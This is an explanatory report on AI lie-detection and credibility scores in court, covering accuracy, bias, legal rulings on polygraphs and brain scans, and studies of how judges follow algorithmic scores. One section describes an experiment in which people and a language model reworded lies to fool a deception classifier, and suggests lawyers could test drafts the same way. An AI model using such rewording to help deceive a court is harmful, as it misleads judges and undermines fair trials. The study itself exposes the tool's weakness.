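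Huang and colleagues compared lie detection within and across countries, using 1,695 clips from the American, German, Vietnamese and Bulgarian versions of *To Tell the Truth*, a television game in which impostors pretend to have another person's profession. Their system averaged 62.6% when they trained and tested it within one country and 57.7% when they tested it on a different one. Two-thirds of the clips show impostors, so a program that always answered "lie" would be right on 66.7% of the whole collection, which is better than either result.

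Language matters especially for text models. About 82% of the reports in the meta-analysis used English data, and the review cites evidence that some verbal signs of lying don't transfer between languages. Many people who testify in European courts speak other languages or use an interpreter. No one knows how many more of them a model trained on English would wrongly classify as lying.

Earlier work on the trial clips showed that software can use a speaker's sex as a shortcut, but a court can't infer from this how often a given product wrongly labels honest women as liars compared with honest men. Researchers could already compare results by ethnicity using the collection of people describing acquaintances, which contains equal numbers of Black and white men and women, 80 in all. Yet in their main results for that collection, Zhang, Huang, Miah and their colleagues report a single accuracy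 figure for everyone.

Nobody appears to have published error rates for witnesses with a disability or a history of trauma. The meta-analysis compares models by data source, labelling method and type of software, but not by any characteristic of the speaker. There is good reason to expect errors with these witnesses, because even when telling the truth, an autistic witness may avoid eye contact, a witness with a speech impairment may pause often, and a traumatised witness may give a fragmented account.

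### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the judge already doubts the passenger because she looked away and hesitated, and the software then flags her too. The flag may be based on the same behaviour, in which case it doesn't independently support the judge's doubt, even though it feels like a second opinion.

Suppose judges' impressions are also right 67% of the time, which is generous, since the usual research figure for people is about 54%. Of the 1,000 witnesses, the judge would doubt 134 liars and 264 honest people. If the software's errors were unrelated to the judge's, it would flag 67% of those liars and 33% of those honest witnesses, or about 90 and 87 people. A witness whom the judge doubted and the software flagged would then have a 51% chance of being a liar, compared with 34% on the judge's impression alone.

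If the software responds to exactly the same signs as the judge, it flags all 398 people whom the judge already doubted, and the chance stays at 34%. A judge who multiplied by 2.03 a second time would be counting the hesitation twice.

Real software would probably fall between these extremes. Suppose it flagged 80% of the liars and 60% of the honest witnesses among those the judge doubted. It would flag 107 liars and 158 honest witnesses, so the chance that a flagged witness had lied would be 40%. The correct second multiplier is the likelihood ratio *among witnesses who gave the judge the same impression*, here 0.80 / 0.60, or 1.33. Researchers can't get this ratio from developers' overall accuracy figures. To estimate it, they would have to record a judge's impression and the software's output for the same witnesses, and know who had lied.

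AI lie detectors and judges use much of the same information. Teams in *SVC 2026* received measurements of facial movement, gaze, emotional expression and sound, all of which a judge can also see or hear in some form. The winning team turned its facial measurements into sentences and had a language model interpret them, much as a person might.

Text models may share cues with people as well. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, cite research suggesting that people mostly rely on valid cues to detect lies and fail because those cues are weak. In their own experiment, people who rewrote statements to change a classifier's verdict altered the features that theories of lying predict. But software can also pick up patterns that a judge would miss, such as small differences in word frequency,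 and these could give the judge new information.

Two programs trained on the same trial clips may also make the same mistakes, so a prosecutor who files matching reports from both has not necessarily doubled the evidence.

### Prepared witnesses

All these calculations assume that witnesses behave like the people in the tests. Many witnesses go over their evidence with a lawyer or reread their statement before trial. This preparation may make an honest witness sound rehearsed and leave a liar with fewer hesitations and contradictions for the software to detect.

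Some witnesses will also try to beat the tool. Pfründer and colleagues tested this with a text classifier that had been right 78% of the time on written personal stories. People and a language model reworded statements to reverse the classifier's verdict while keeping the meaning. Afterwards it was right less than half the time. The classifier labelled as true 90.6% of the lies reworded by the language model and 52.7% of those reworded by people. It also labelled as deceptive 52.2% of the true statements that people reworded.

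Even when the researchers asked the language model only to paraphrase, without mentioning deception, 35.4% of the lies passed as truthful, while hardly any true statements changed label. Pfründer and colleagues suggest that retelling, summarising or translating a lie might have the same effect. This matters in court because the written statement may be a police officer's summary or an interpreter's version.

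Even a modest effect could make a weak tool useless. If preparation helped half of the liars whom the imaginary 67% tool would have caught to avoid detection, the tool would flag 33.5% of liars and 33% of honest witnesses. The likelihood ratio would be almost exactly 1, so neither a flag nor a clean result would help the judge decide whether a witness was lying.

The experiment probably overstates what a witness could do alone. It used one classifier and only statements that the classifier had first judged correctly and with high confidence. The people and the language model also had up to ten attempts and saw a new score after each one. A witness answering questions in court would not see these scores, but a lawyer with the same software could test drafts of a written statement this way.

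## How have courts treated lie detectors so far?

As of late 2026, two English-language searches, one of the web and one of news, had found no case of a court using an AI credibility score to judge live testimony. This is thin evidence that no such case exists, because the searches could easily have missed an unpublished ruling, a case reported only in another language, or a judge who consulted a tool privately. Some courts have accepted EyeDetect results, as Oravec noted, but EyeDetect rates a person's answers in a separate session at a screen, not their testimony in court.

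Lawyers have come closer than judges to using AI lie detection. Bloomberg Government's *AI Can Tell if You're Lying, App Marketed to Lawyers Contends* (2025) describes TruthOrLie, a product for depositions, where lawyers question witnesses under oath before a US trial. The company trained it on videos of known lies, and it displays up to four red bars when it rates an answer as a lie. Its founder puts its accuracy at over 70%, based on internal testing. In his example, a witness denies being close to a board member, and a lawyer who sees four bars might then ask how often the two have gone on holiday together. If the witness admits to the holidays, the court may hear the admission without learning about the software.

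Wexler, a rival product, compares a witness's answers with the case documents and flags possible contradictions, which the lawyer can look up. This is much closer to how judges assess credibility. Lexitas' vendor page *AI and Witness Reading* promotes a tool that compares a witness only with her own behaviour that day and flags anomalies without calling them lies. The company argues that this makes cultural differences, such as norms about eye contact, irrelevant to the scoring. That may help with a witness who never makes eye contact, but the passenger might behave differently when asked about the crash simply because the crash upset her.

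### Borders, police stations and the Pentagon

The best-known test of lie detection at a border was iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded research project that ran from 2016 to 2019. Travellers answered questions from an animated border guard while software analysed their faces for signs of deception. The researchers ran pilots in Hungary, Greece and Latvia, but no country adopted the system for regular use.

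Patrick Breyer, then a German member of the European Parliament, asked the EU's research agency for the project's internal documents, including its ethical and legal assessments. The agency withheld many of them to protect the developers' commercial interests. The EU's General Court partly annulled that refusal in 2021 but let the agency withhold information specific to the system, and the Court of Justice dismissed Breyer's appeal in 2023. Because those rulings concerned the public's access to documents, a defendant who wants to know how software assessed his witness would rely on different rules.

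In 2018, Spain's National Police began using VeriPol in real investigations. The tool analysed robbery reports to estimate whether the person reporting the crime had invented it. Its developers trained it on 1,122 reports and reported an accuracy of about 91%. Police officers wrote up the reports, so VeriPol may partly have measured how officers write. The police stopped using it in 2024, saying that its results had no validity in court.

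Stanciuc (2026), in *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff*, describes a five-year budget request for "Polygraph Next", which would test the Pentagon's own staff by combining automated scoring with sensors that take readings from the body at a distance. Congress had not approved the money by late September 2026. The agency responsible, which runs federal background checks, had already funded research on EyeDetect, which looks for deception in eye movements. *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon's vetting modernization* (Biometric Update) reports mixed results from a test on military intelligence personnel. In response, the agency commissioned a new scoring algorithm and began field trials, although the rules on security clearances did not explicitly authorize officials to base decisions on such scores.

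In July 2026 the Pentagon was preparing tools to estimate trustworthiness from text, voices and faces. By the end of September the agency was telling reporters that its current polygraph research involved no generative AI, large language models, micro-expression analysis or voice analysis (Sternstein, 2026, *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*). It did not address another type of model described in its slides, which looks for patterns of "deceptive speech", and it may return to the excluded technologies later.

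### The polygraph in Germany

There are no rulings on AI scores, so the best guide to how a court might react is how courts have treated older lie detectors. In 1954 the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's Federal Court of Justice, barred the polygraph from criminal proceedings, even if the accused agreed to it and regardless of whether it worked. The court objected that the polygraph records bodily processes closely tied to a person's state of mind, so the accused answers unconsciously and cannot prevent it. Austria's Supreme Court adopted this reasoning in OGH (1977) and extended the ban to preliminary inquiries.

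Germany's Bundesgerichtshof changed its position on polygraphs in *BGH 1 StR 156/98* (1998). A man on trial in Mannheim for sexually abusing a child had asked for a polygraph test to support his denial. The trial court refused because the test would interfere with his freedom of decision and turn him into a mere object of the proceedings. On appeal, the Bundesgerichtshof heard four scientific experts and found this reasoning wrong. It held that human dignity includes the freedom to decide for oneself, so a court could not invoke it to stop an accused person from trying to clear his name. The judges also thought the earlier court had overestimated what a polygraph can reveal, since no known pattern of bodily reactions is specific to lying.

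The man lost anyway, because the court declared the test "completely unsuitable" as evidence. In the most common version of the test, the examiner asks about ten questions. Three concern the crime ("Did you steal the watch?") and three or four are control questions about similar but older misconduct ("Did you ever take anything valuable while at school?"). In theory, a guilty person reacts more strongly to the questions about the crime, and an innocent person to the control questions. The examiner scores each difference in reaction from −3 to +3 and adds up the scores. The examiner treats a total of −6 or lower as a sign of guilt, +6 or higher as a sign of innocence, and anything in between as undecided.

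The judges did not accept the theory. An innocent man who may lose his job or custody of his children has good reason to react strongly to a question about the crime. The examiner also has to invent control questions that disturb an innocent person more than the accusation does, but a guilty person less. He can't check whether he has succeeded. Suspects can quickly learn to distort the readings by biting their tongues or doing mental arithmetic.

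Supporters of the polygraph pointed to studies in which it was right about 70 to 90% of the time. The court gave these figures no weight. Laboratory experiments with staged crimes do not reproduce the fear and motives of a real suspect, and the studies of real cases had a selection problem. Canadian police had tested suspects in 402 cases between 1980 and 1984, but researchers could use only the 89 in which something seemed to confirm who was guilty. In 52 of those, the suspect had failed the test and the confirmation was a confession, which physical evidence backed up only once. A suspect may confess because he failed the test, and even a false confession then counts as a success for the polygraph. A guilty suspect who passes rarely confesses, so his case drops out of the study. Verdicts cause a similar problem when researchers use them to label video clips.

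Finally, the court objected that nobody could check how the test had worked in a particular case, so a judge would have to accept the result without being able to understand how it was reached. The judge would then fail in the duty to decide independently and take final responsibility for the decision.

The ruling has held. In 2010 the Bundesgerichtshof went further and said that the basic objections to the control-question test would stand even if the result had slight value as evidence, according to *Untersuchung mittels eines Polygraphen (Lügendetektor) als ungeeignetes Beweismittel*, a commentary on that decision. In *BGH 5 StR 154/18* (2018), the court dismissed another complaint about a polygraph in a single sentence.

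### The polygraph in the United States

Edward Scheffer, a US airman, worked undercover on drug investigations and agreed to regular drug and lie-detector tests. In April 1992 he gave a urine sample and then took a polygraph test, where he denied using drugs and the examiner saw no deception. The urine contained methamphetamine. At his court-martial Scheffer testified that he had not knowingly taken it and wanted to use the polygraph result to support this. A military rule of evidence excluded all such results, and the court convicted him.

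In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court voted eight to one to uphold the military rule excluding polygraph evidence. The justices found no scientific consensus on the polygraph, with estimates of its accuracy ranging from about 87% to no better than a coin toss. The President, who issues the military rules, could therefore reasonably exclude polygraph evidence altogether. Scheffer could still tell the court his own version of events, and the rule kept out only an expert's opinion that he was being truthful.

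Scheffer also argued that the Defense Department could hardly call polygraphs unreliable when it routinely used them. The Court answered that the department used them mainly to screen staff and sometimes to guide investigations, where mistakes have less severe consequences than at a criminal trial. The same reasoning would apply if someone cited Polygraph Next as proof that AI lie detection is ready for court.

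In the judgment's best-known passage, Justice Thomas wrote that in an American criminal trial "the jury is the lie detector". He argued that a fingerprint or DNA expert tells jurors something they could not work out for themselves, whereas a polygraph examiner only adds a second opinion on whether the witness is truthful. He added that jurors might give that opinion too much weight because it looks scientific. Only three other justices joined this part, so it is not a holding of the Court. Justice Kennedy, writing for himself and three colleagues, thought the argument underrated jurors and doubted that a total ban on polygraph evidence was wise.

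US courts remain free to differ on whether to admit polygraph results. In 1998 most states excluded them completely, some federal courts left the decision to the trial judge, and New Mexico generally admitted them.

### Brain tests

A federal appeal court considered brain imaging evidence in United States v. Semrau (2012). Lorne Semrau, a psychologist accused of defrauding public health insurance, hired a company to scan his brain while he answered questions about his billing. The scanner measured blood flow, on the theory that lying makes certain regions work harder. One scan indicated that he was truthful and another that he was deceptive. The company attributed the second result to tiredness and scanned him again, and the new scan indicated that he was truthful.

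The trial judge excluded the evidence, and the appeal court agreed. The laboratory studies had used volunteers who lied on instruction and risked nothing, so nobody knew how often the method failed with real defendants. Semrau had also arranged the scans without telling the prosecution, so he could have kept quiet about a bad result. The company's expert admitted that he could not tell whether any particular answer was true, only whether Semrau had been truthful overall. A single score for the passenger's whole statement has the same limitation.

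In 2008 a court in Pune, India, found Aditi Sharma guilty of poisoning her former fiancé and sentenced her to life imprisonment. The judge relied on a brain-based test together with other evidence. Investigators had attached electrodes to her head and read out statements about the crime while she sat in silence. Software then searched the recording for patterns that supposedly showed she remembered doing what the statements described and had not just heard about it. A higher court later suspended the sentence and released her on bail while she appealed.

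In Selvi v. State of Karnataka (2010), the Indian Supreme Court considered brain tests, polygraphs and interrogation under so-called truth drugs. It held that the authorities may not use any of them without the person's consent, because this would violate personal liberty and the right against self-incrimination. Even with consent, the results are not admissible, since the person has no conscious control over the responses. But a court may consider evidence that the police find through a voluntary test, such as a murder weapon. Apart from this exception for leads, the ruling resembles the position the Bundesgerichtshof took in 1954 and gave up in 1998.

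### Courts that give the results some weight

German family courts were using polygraphs while the criminal courts still banned them. The 1998 judgment lists several examples from disputes over children. In one, decided six months before that judgment, a court in Oldenburg relied on a test that gave a 95% probability that the suspicion against a father was unfounded. These courts had to decide about a child's future whether or not anyone could prove abuse, which may explain why they accepted weaker evidence.

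Belgium passed a law on the polygraph in 2020. The police need the person's consent, refusing has no legal consequences, and a court may use the result only in support of other evidence. This limits the harm a wrong result can do, but a supporting result can still decide the case if the other evidence is finely balanced.

Panels of the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which hears doping appeals, have reached no consensus on lie detectors, according to LALIVE's *Deception and Detection* (2021). In a 2008 case, arbitrators gave an athlete's statements during a polygraph test no more weight than any other statements. In 2012, the panel in the cyclist Alberto Contador's case accepted that passing a polygraph test added some force to his denial, but found that it could not outweigh the other evidence, and banned him. *Deception and Detection* also considers newer tools based on eye tracking, AI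 and brain imaging, and concludes that fairness and proportionality favour excluding them.

In nearly all of these cases, an accused person offered a test that he had passed or hoped to pass. The passenger, by contrast, is not on trial, the prosecution is using the score against her, and she may never have agreed to the analysis. Software can analyse a recording without sensors or the witness's cooperation, so the consent that persuaded the Bundesgerichtshof to drop its constitutional objection could be missing. A prosecutor might reply that, as the same judgment accepts, judges may already take account of blushing and stammering without asking permission. That argument is stronger for software that detects a frown than for software that measures pulse or skin temperature, which no judge can see.

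### When the expert is a psychologist

German courts do accept one kind of expert help with credibility, in which a psychologist interviews a witness, often a child who reports sexual abuse, and advises on whether the account is likely to come from real experience. The Bundesgerichtshof's *BGH 1 StR 618/98* (1999) sets minimum standards for this work. *Expertise Glaubhaftigkeitsbegutachtung*, a report from Germany's commissioner on child sexual abuse (UBSKM), treats the judgment as the foundation of current case law.

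A court in Ansbach sentenced a man to six and a half years for abusing his adoptive daughter, after the court's psychologist found the 14-year-old's account credible. The defence had pointed out specific flaws in the psychologist's methods, with support from a university specialist, and asked for a second expert. The trial court had refused, mainly because it knew the first expert to be careful and experienced. The Bundesgerichtshof overturned the conviction because a court that receives detailed criticism of an expert's method has to address it and cannot simply vouch for the expert.

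Under the 1999 standards, the psychologist starts by assuming that the statement is untrue and looks for realistic explanations for it. The witness may be lying, may have absorbed suggestions from adults, or may have filled gaps in her memory. The psychologist concludes that the account is based on experience only if the facts rule out these explanations. The initial assumption is a way of testing the statement, not a finding that she lied.

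The test includes an analysis of the statement's content. Unusual details, unexpected complications and spontaneous corrections count in favour of the account, because they are hard to invent and liars tend to avoid admitting mistakes. Each sign alone is only slightly better than chance, but together they do considerably better, though the court noted that studies had found sizeable margins of error. The court also barred experts from counting the signs and declaring the statement true once the total passes a threshold. A lack of such signs does not prove a lie, since fear or a poor memory can also produce a bare account. The signs also cannot distinguish a true memory from a suggested one, because a witness who believes a false memory is not trying to deceive.

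A credibility score would have trouble meeting these standards. A threshold usually turns the score into a verdict, and missing detail counts as a sign of lying if the training data link the two. The score does not account for the possibility that the driver talked about a green light so often that the passenger came to remember one. The 1999 judgment also requires the expert to name the hypotheses and methods, so that the parties, or at least other experts, can check how the expert reached her conclusion. The judges criticised the Ansbach psychologist for listing two little-known tests without describing them. A vendor that keeps its model secret would give the court even less to check.

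German judges may ask for such an opinion only exceptionally. Ordinarily they assess credibility themselves.

### Would a more accurate tool satisfy the courts?

Unreliability is the objection that better software could most obviously overcome. According to the 1998 judgment, a test result could have some value as evidence if a broad enough body of data showed that certain bodily reactions are closely linked to true or false statements, whatever the reason. The 2010 decision indicates that a slight improvement would not be enough. A German court might have to reconsider at some point between a slight link and a close one, but neither decision gives a figure.

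The court went too far in holding that a success rate measured in a group has nothing to do with the individual case, since that reasoning would also bar courts from using DNA statistics. A judge can learn something about the passenger from a likelihood ratio if it comes from a sound study of people who resembled her and faced similar pressures. The court's finding that no such study of the polygraph existed was more convincing.

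Greater accuracy would not answer the objection that lie detection intrudes on the person, and might strengthen it. In 1998 the Bundesgerichtshof saw little threat to human dignity in the polygraph, partly because it could not reveal whether someone was lying. A machine able to do so would come much closer to the view into the soul that troubled the judges in 1954. Consent might still answer the objection for an accused person who asks for the test, but it could not for a witness whose interview the police analysed without asking her. The Indian court's reasoning, which rests on a person's lack of control over their responses, would also apply to a perfect machine.

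Whether a judge would give a score too much weight depends on what the judge takes it to mean. Following a more accurate score leads to fewer mistakes. But where few witnesses lie, even an accurate tool flags many honest ones, and a judge who treated each flag as near proof would wrongly disbelieve them. Experiments with jurors and judges give some idea of how likely judges are to treat a flag that way.

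Justice Thomas also worried that trials would turn into arguments about the machine. That problem could shrink if everyone came to trust one method, as has largely happened with DNA profiling. But software changes often, so an accuracy figure for last year's version may not hold for the version that scored the passenger.

The hardest objection to overcome is that the machine takes over the judge's or jury's task. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 262* advises prosecutors to argue that even a reliable and properly administered polygraph test would not help jurors, who can judge witnesses by common sense. This is a weak argument about accuracy, because people are so poor at spotting lies, but it makes more sense as a claim about who should decide. As the tool becomes more accurate, a judge has less reason to disagree with it, and more of the real decision moves to the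 people who built it.

In *AI-based Polygraphs*, Ibold (2024) applies this concern to software that analyses video and voice. A German judge may convict only if personally convinced of the facts, and Ibold sees two obstacles to relying on an AI polygraph for this. Biased training data make it less reliable, and because it is a black box, nobody can explain how it reached a result. Such software also assumes that lying produces a specific response, an idea the court's experts had rejected in 1998. Ibold says these systems catch 85 to 95% of lies, which is far more than recent systems have caught on unfamiliar recordings. The figure also does not show how many honest people the systems flag as liars.

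Ibold supports the point about explanation with a 2022 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice on the screening of airline passenger data. The Court warned that it might be impossible to understand why an AI program had produced a match. An official's individual review of the match would then be pointless, and the person affected might lose the right to an effective remedy in court. A judge reviewing a score of −34 would face much the same problem. The judge could compare the score with the camera footage, but could not find out whether the software had reacted to a lie, an accent or bad lighting.

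The 1998 judgment leaves some doubt about whether a judge must understand a tool in order to use it. It says that a close statistical link could count, whatever the reason for it, which suggests that an unexplained but well-tested score might serve as one piece of evidence among others. But it also requires that the court be able to follow and check the result, which suggests that the judge must understand the tool. The two passages are consistent if the judge may give an accurate score some weight but may not let it settle whether the passenger lied. On that reading, Ibold's black-box objection would limit how a judge could use even a very accurate score, but would not exclude it.

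## Do people, including judges, follow the score?

Most research on this question uses members of the public. They read a short written statement, see a prediction from lie-detection software and decide whether the writer was lying. How closely they follow the prediction depends a lot on whether they asked for it.

In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (2024), von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues collected 1,536 statements from 768 people about their weekend plans. Each person wrote one true statement and one false one, and could earn £2 by making the false one convincing. The language model the researchers trained on these statements was right 67% of the time, but it labeled too many statements as lies. It correctly identified 81% of the lies but only 53% of the true statements.

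Another 2,040 people then judged one statement each. They knew that half of the statements in the collection were lies and that an accusation could cost the writer a bonus, and they earned 50p for a correct answer. The researchers assigned them at random to four groups of 510. The Baseline group had no software, and everyone in the Forced group saw its prediction. People in the other two groups could buy the prediction for 5p. Buyers in the Choice group received it, while those in the Blocked group learned that it was unavailable and got their money back.

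| Group | Accused the writer | Accused after a "lie" prediction | Accused after a "truth" prediction | Judgments that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 19% | – | – | 46% |
| Forced | 30% | 40% | 13% | 56% |
| Blocked | 23% | – | – | 48% |
| Choice | 32% | 85% (buyers only) | 6% (buyers only) | 51% |

People without the software accused the writer only 19% of the time, although they knew that half of the statements were lies. In the Forced group, most people accepted a prediction of "truth", but only 40% accused the writer after a prediction of "lie". The 31% of the Choice group who bought the prediction mostly followed it whether it was "truth" or "lie", and 85% of those who saw "lie" accused the writer. The 85% figure comes from about 106 people, so it is less precise than the size of the whole study suggests.

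### Why it matters who asked for the score

The prediction itself caused most of the change in the buyers' behaviour. The Blocked group tested whether buyers were simply suspicious people who would have accused the writer anyway. People in that group who asked for a prediction but never got one accused the writer 28% of the time, compared with 21% of those who didn't ask. This gap could be due to chance, and even if it is real, it is far too small to explain the 85% accusation rate.

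The Forced group presumably contained the same mix of people, about a third of whom would have asked for the prediction. Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that the rest ignored it completely, and the figures fit this fairly well. If 31% of the Forced group acted like the buyers, the other 69% must have accused about 20% of the time after "lie" and 16% after "truth" to produce the results in the table. Both rates are close to the 19% accusation rate among people who had no software.

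This calculation assumes that people treat a free prediction like one they have paid for, which may be wrong. Someone who has spent 5p on a prediction may feel committed to using it, and the researchers say that a free tool might attract more users who follow it less. People were also more likely to buy the prediction if they thought the software was better than the average person, or better than they were, but how guilty they would feel about a false accusation made no difference.

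If the prosecutor files a report on the passenger, the judge is in roughly the position of the Forced group. A judge who orders the analysis is more like a buyer, having already decided that the software can add something. If a ministry installs the tool in every courtroom, the situation is mixed, because the ministry chose the tool but the judge uses it. If judges can choose whether to consult it, the tool will have most influence on those who trust it most. An average across all judges would then understate the risk to a party who appears before one of those judges.

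Following the prediction was the profitable strategy in this experiment, because participants who always did so would have been right 67% of the time. But half of the statements were lies. If only 20% of witnesses lied, only about 30% of those this software flagged would be liars, and a judge who disbelieved 85% of the flagged witnesses would be wrong about most of those they disbelieved.

### People who can overrule the software

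Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020), in *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, found almost no sign that people followed the software. In their study, 586 people rated similar statements, about plans for the coming week, on a slider from 0 (certainly truthful) to 100 (certainly deceptive). For one group, the slider started at the neutral midpoint of 50. For a second group, it started at the software's score, and people could move it anywhere. A third group could move it by no more than 10 points.

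The software alone was right 69% of the time, and people without it were right 50% of the time. People who saw its score and could overrule it did barely better, at 51%. They recognised more of the true statements than the software did (76% compared with 60%) but caught only 25% of the lies, while the software caught 76%. The group with the 10-point limit was right 67% of the time, mainly because the limit stopped them from changing most of the software's verdicts.

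People who could move the slider freely agreed with the software's verdict on 47% of the statements, the same rate as people who never saw its score. The slider started at the software's score, which should have anchored people's answers and raised agreement. One reason it did not may be that the scores were often inconclusive. More than half lay between 40 and 60, where a small adjustment is enough to turn "lie" into "truth".

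In the experiment with the invented classifier, people also knew how accurate the model was, and each rated ten statements on a slider. When the model predicted deception, they moved its rating towards "truthful" by an average of 22 points out of 100 if they believed it was 54% accurate, and by 17 points if they believed it was 89% accurate. When it predicted truthfulness, they moved its rating towards "deceptive" by an average of 8 and 3 points respectively. People departed further from the model's confident predictions, especially of deception, contrary to what Loconte and colleagues had expected for an accurate model.

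This doesn't show that a judge will be safely sceptical of a very confident score. A participant who moves a rating from −45 to −20 has changed it a lot but still thinks the statement is a lie. Extreme ratings also leave more room to move towards the middle, so anyone who prefers cautious answers will end up further from a confident prediction than from a hesitant one. This probably explains part of the result, but it doesn't easily explain all of it, because participants moved further as confidence grew for predictions of deception but not for predictions of truthfulness. With the 89% model, though, how far they moved did not vary significantly with confidence.

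The difference between the two groups is a better measure of the model's influence, because the researchers assigned participants at random. People with the accurate model reached an AUC of 0.76, and people with the weak one 0.57. The statements came from the same pool, so nearly all of this gap must come from the predictions. People therefore relied heavily on the accurate model, though less than they should have if accuracy was the only aim, since the model alone scored 0.90. Those who thought they were better than the model tended to depart further from its predictions.

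Differences in design help explain why these three experiments disagree. Kleinberg and Verschuere presented the score as the judgment of an AI programme, without an accuracy figure, and many of the scores were close to the middle. Von Schenk and colleagues gave a verdict of "true" or "false", which is harder to adjust slightly. Loconte and colleagues stated the accuracy but paid nothing for correct answers. They also measured distance on a slider, while von Schenk and colleagues counted accusations. In all three experiments, people who had not asked for the software's help were reluctant to accept its result when it indicated a lie.

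That reluctance would help the passenger if judges shared it, but it may well be weaker in court than it was online. The usual explanation for it is that people assume honesty until something makes them suspicious, and at a trial the prosecutor gives the judge reason to be suspicious before the judge has read any score. A judge also can't avoid the question of honesty just to be polite.

### Mock jurors and machine evidence

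Mock-juror studies test how people weigh a lie-detection result alongside other evidence in a criminal trial. In *The Influence of fMRI Lie Detection Evidence on Juror Decision-Making*, McCabe, Castel and Rhodes (2011) gave 330 potential jurors a two-page account of the trial of a man accused of killing his estranged wife and her lover. The participants were students at Colorado State University, according to Jarrett (2011) in *Brain scans could influence jurors more than other forms of evidence*. Some versions of the account included incriminating results from a brain scan, a polygraph or a camera that measures facial temperature. Another version had no lie-detection evidence.

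Of the students who read about the brain scan, 76% thought the defendant guilty, compared with between 47% and 53% in the other versions. The polygraph and the heat camera therefore had little or no effect, which counts against the general fear that jurors will believe any machine. The groups were small, perhaps 65 people each, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

In a further version, cross-examination raised doubts about whether the brain scan method worked, and this was enough to bring the share of guilty verdicts back down to about the level in the versions without a scan. The students could apply a warning once they had it. But somebody has to know enough about the tool to give that warning, and a judge who consults software in private will not hear a cross-examination.

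*Neuroimages as evidence in a mens rea defense* (2011), by contrast, reports four experiments in which brain images influenced mock jurors no more than spoken testimony about neuroscience did. Those experiments compared pictures with words as evidence of a defendant's mental state at the time of the crime, whereas McCabe and colleagues compared one kind of lie detector with others. The results are compatible if jurors react to the idea that a test examines the brain directly, whether or not they see a picture.

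These findings don't show whether jurors would treat an AI credibility score like the brain scan or like the polygraph. AI scores have the novelty that brain scans had in 2011, but many people have since learned that AI makes mistakes. The students also decided on guilt, not on whether to believe a particular witness, and professional judges may react differently from students.

### What judges do with risk scores

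For years, American judges have seen scores from risk assessment tools when they decide on bail or sentence. The tools usually use a defendant's age and criminal record to estimate how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or commit another offence, and judges are free to ignore the scores.

Kentucky provides an unusually clear test of what a recommendation adds to a score. Bail judges there already had access to risk scores when, in June 2011, a new policy recommended that they not demand money from defendants with low or moderate risk. It made no such recommendation for high-risk defendants. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compares cases on either side of the cut-off between moderate and high risk, before and after the change. The policy also required judges to consider the scores. Albright estimated that they had already been doing so in about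 80% of cases, and adjusted for the effect of the new requirement. For cases near the cut-off, the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40%.

Albright also looked at defendants who faced minor charges and had no risk factors. A judge could see without any software that these people were low risk, so the score gave judges no new information. Lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected the judges, because a judge who followed it could share the blame with whoever designed it if a released defendant committed a crime.

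Kentucky judges still often overruled the recommendation. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the median judge did so in nearly two-thirds of cases, releasing only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. This is consistent with Albright's result, because a rise of 30 to 40% from a low starting point leaves most decisions unchanged. The effect also shrank over time. The Intercept (2020) reported that releases without money bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but that more than half of this gain had gone by early 2016.

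*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 bail hearings from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A tool recommended either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without depositing money, and each case was randomly assigned to have the recommendation shown to the judge or withheld. Judges made the same choice as the tool in 75.5% of cases when they saw the recommendation and in 69.9% when they did not. Seeing it therefore changed few decisions, and it did not reduce the judges' errors. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect, but it found some signs that the tool made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores, so the small average may hide opposite effects on different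 groups.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail decisions elsewhere. NBER's summary of their research, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, gives how often judges overrode the software.

| Setting | Recommendation | Judges decided otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky (median judge) | No money bail | 63% |
| Dane County | Signature bond | 11% |
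| Dane County | Cash bail | 48% |
| Angelova and colleagues | Release | 12% |
| Angelova and colleagues | Detention | 54% |

In Dane County and in the research by Angelova and colleagues, judges who departed from the software mostly did so to be more lenient, while in Kentucky they did so to be harsher. In all these places, judges may have been moving back towards their usual practice. Dane County judges who hadn't seen the recommendation chose a signature bond in three-quarters of cases, while Kentucky judges were used to demanding money. If credibility scores work the same way, a judge who normally believes witnesses will reject many accusations, and a judge who distrusts friends of the accused will readily accept a flag against the passenger.

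An override doesn't prove that a judge has assessed the case well. Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, reports that the better judges were less likely to release people who faced violent charges or whose cases had aggravating features. The weaker ones tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of whether someone will misbehave. The sample had only 62 judges, but it is plausible that judges who override a credibility score would also do better when they rely on evidence such as camera footage than when they rely on the witness seeming nice.

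*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that sentencing judges in Virginia changed their sentences in response to risk scores but departed from the tool in systematic ways. An earlier version of the paper reports longer sentences for people with high scores and shorter ones for people with low scores, and adds that judges appeared to use the scores less over time. Departures from the tool were more lenient for some groups, but Black defendants received longer sentences than the tool suggested, so a judge's independence from the software does not guarantee a decision free of prejudice.

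### When judges follow more closely

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had modest effects at most and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. This is a fair summary of average effects, although nearly all of the studies are American. Albright's result suggests that judges follow software more when doing so protects them, so a modest average effect doesn't mean that they resist it under all conditions.

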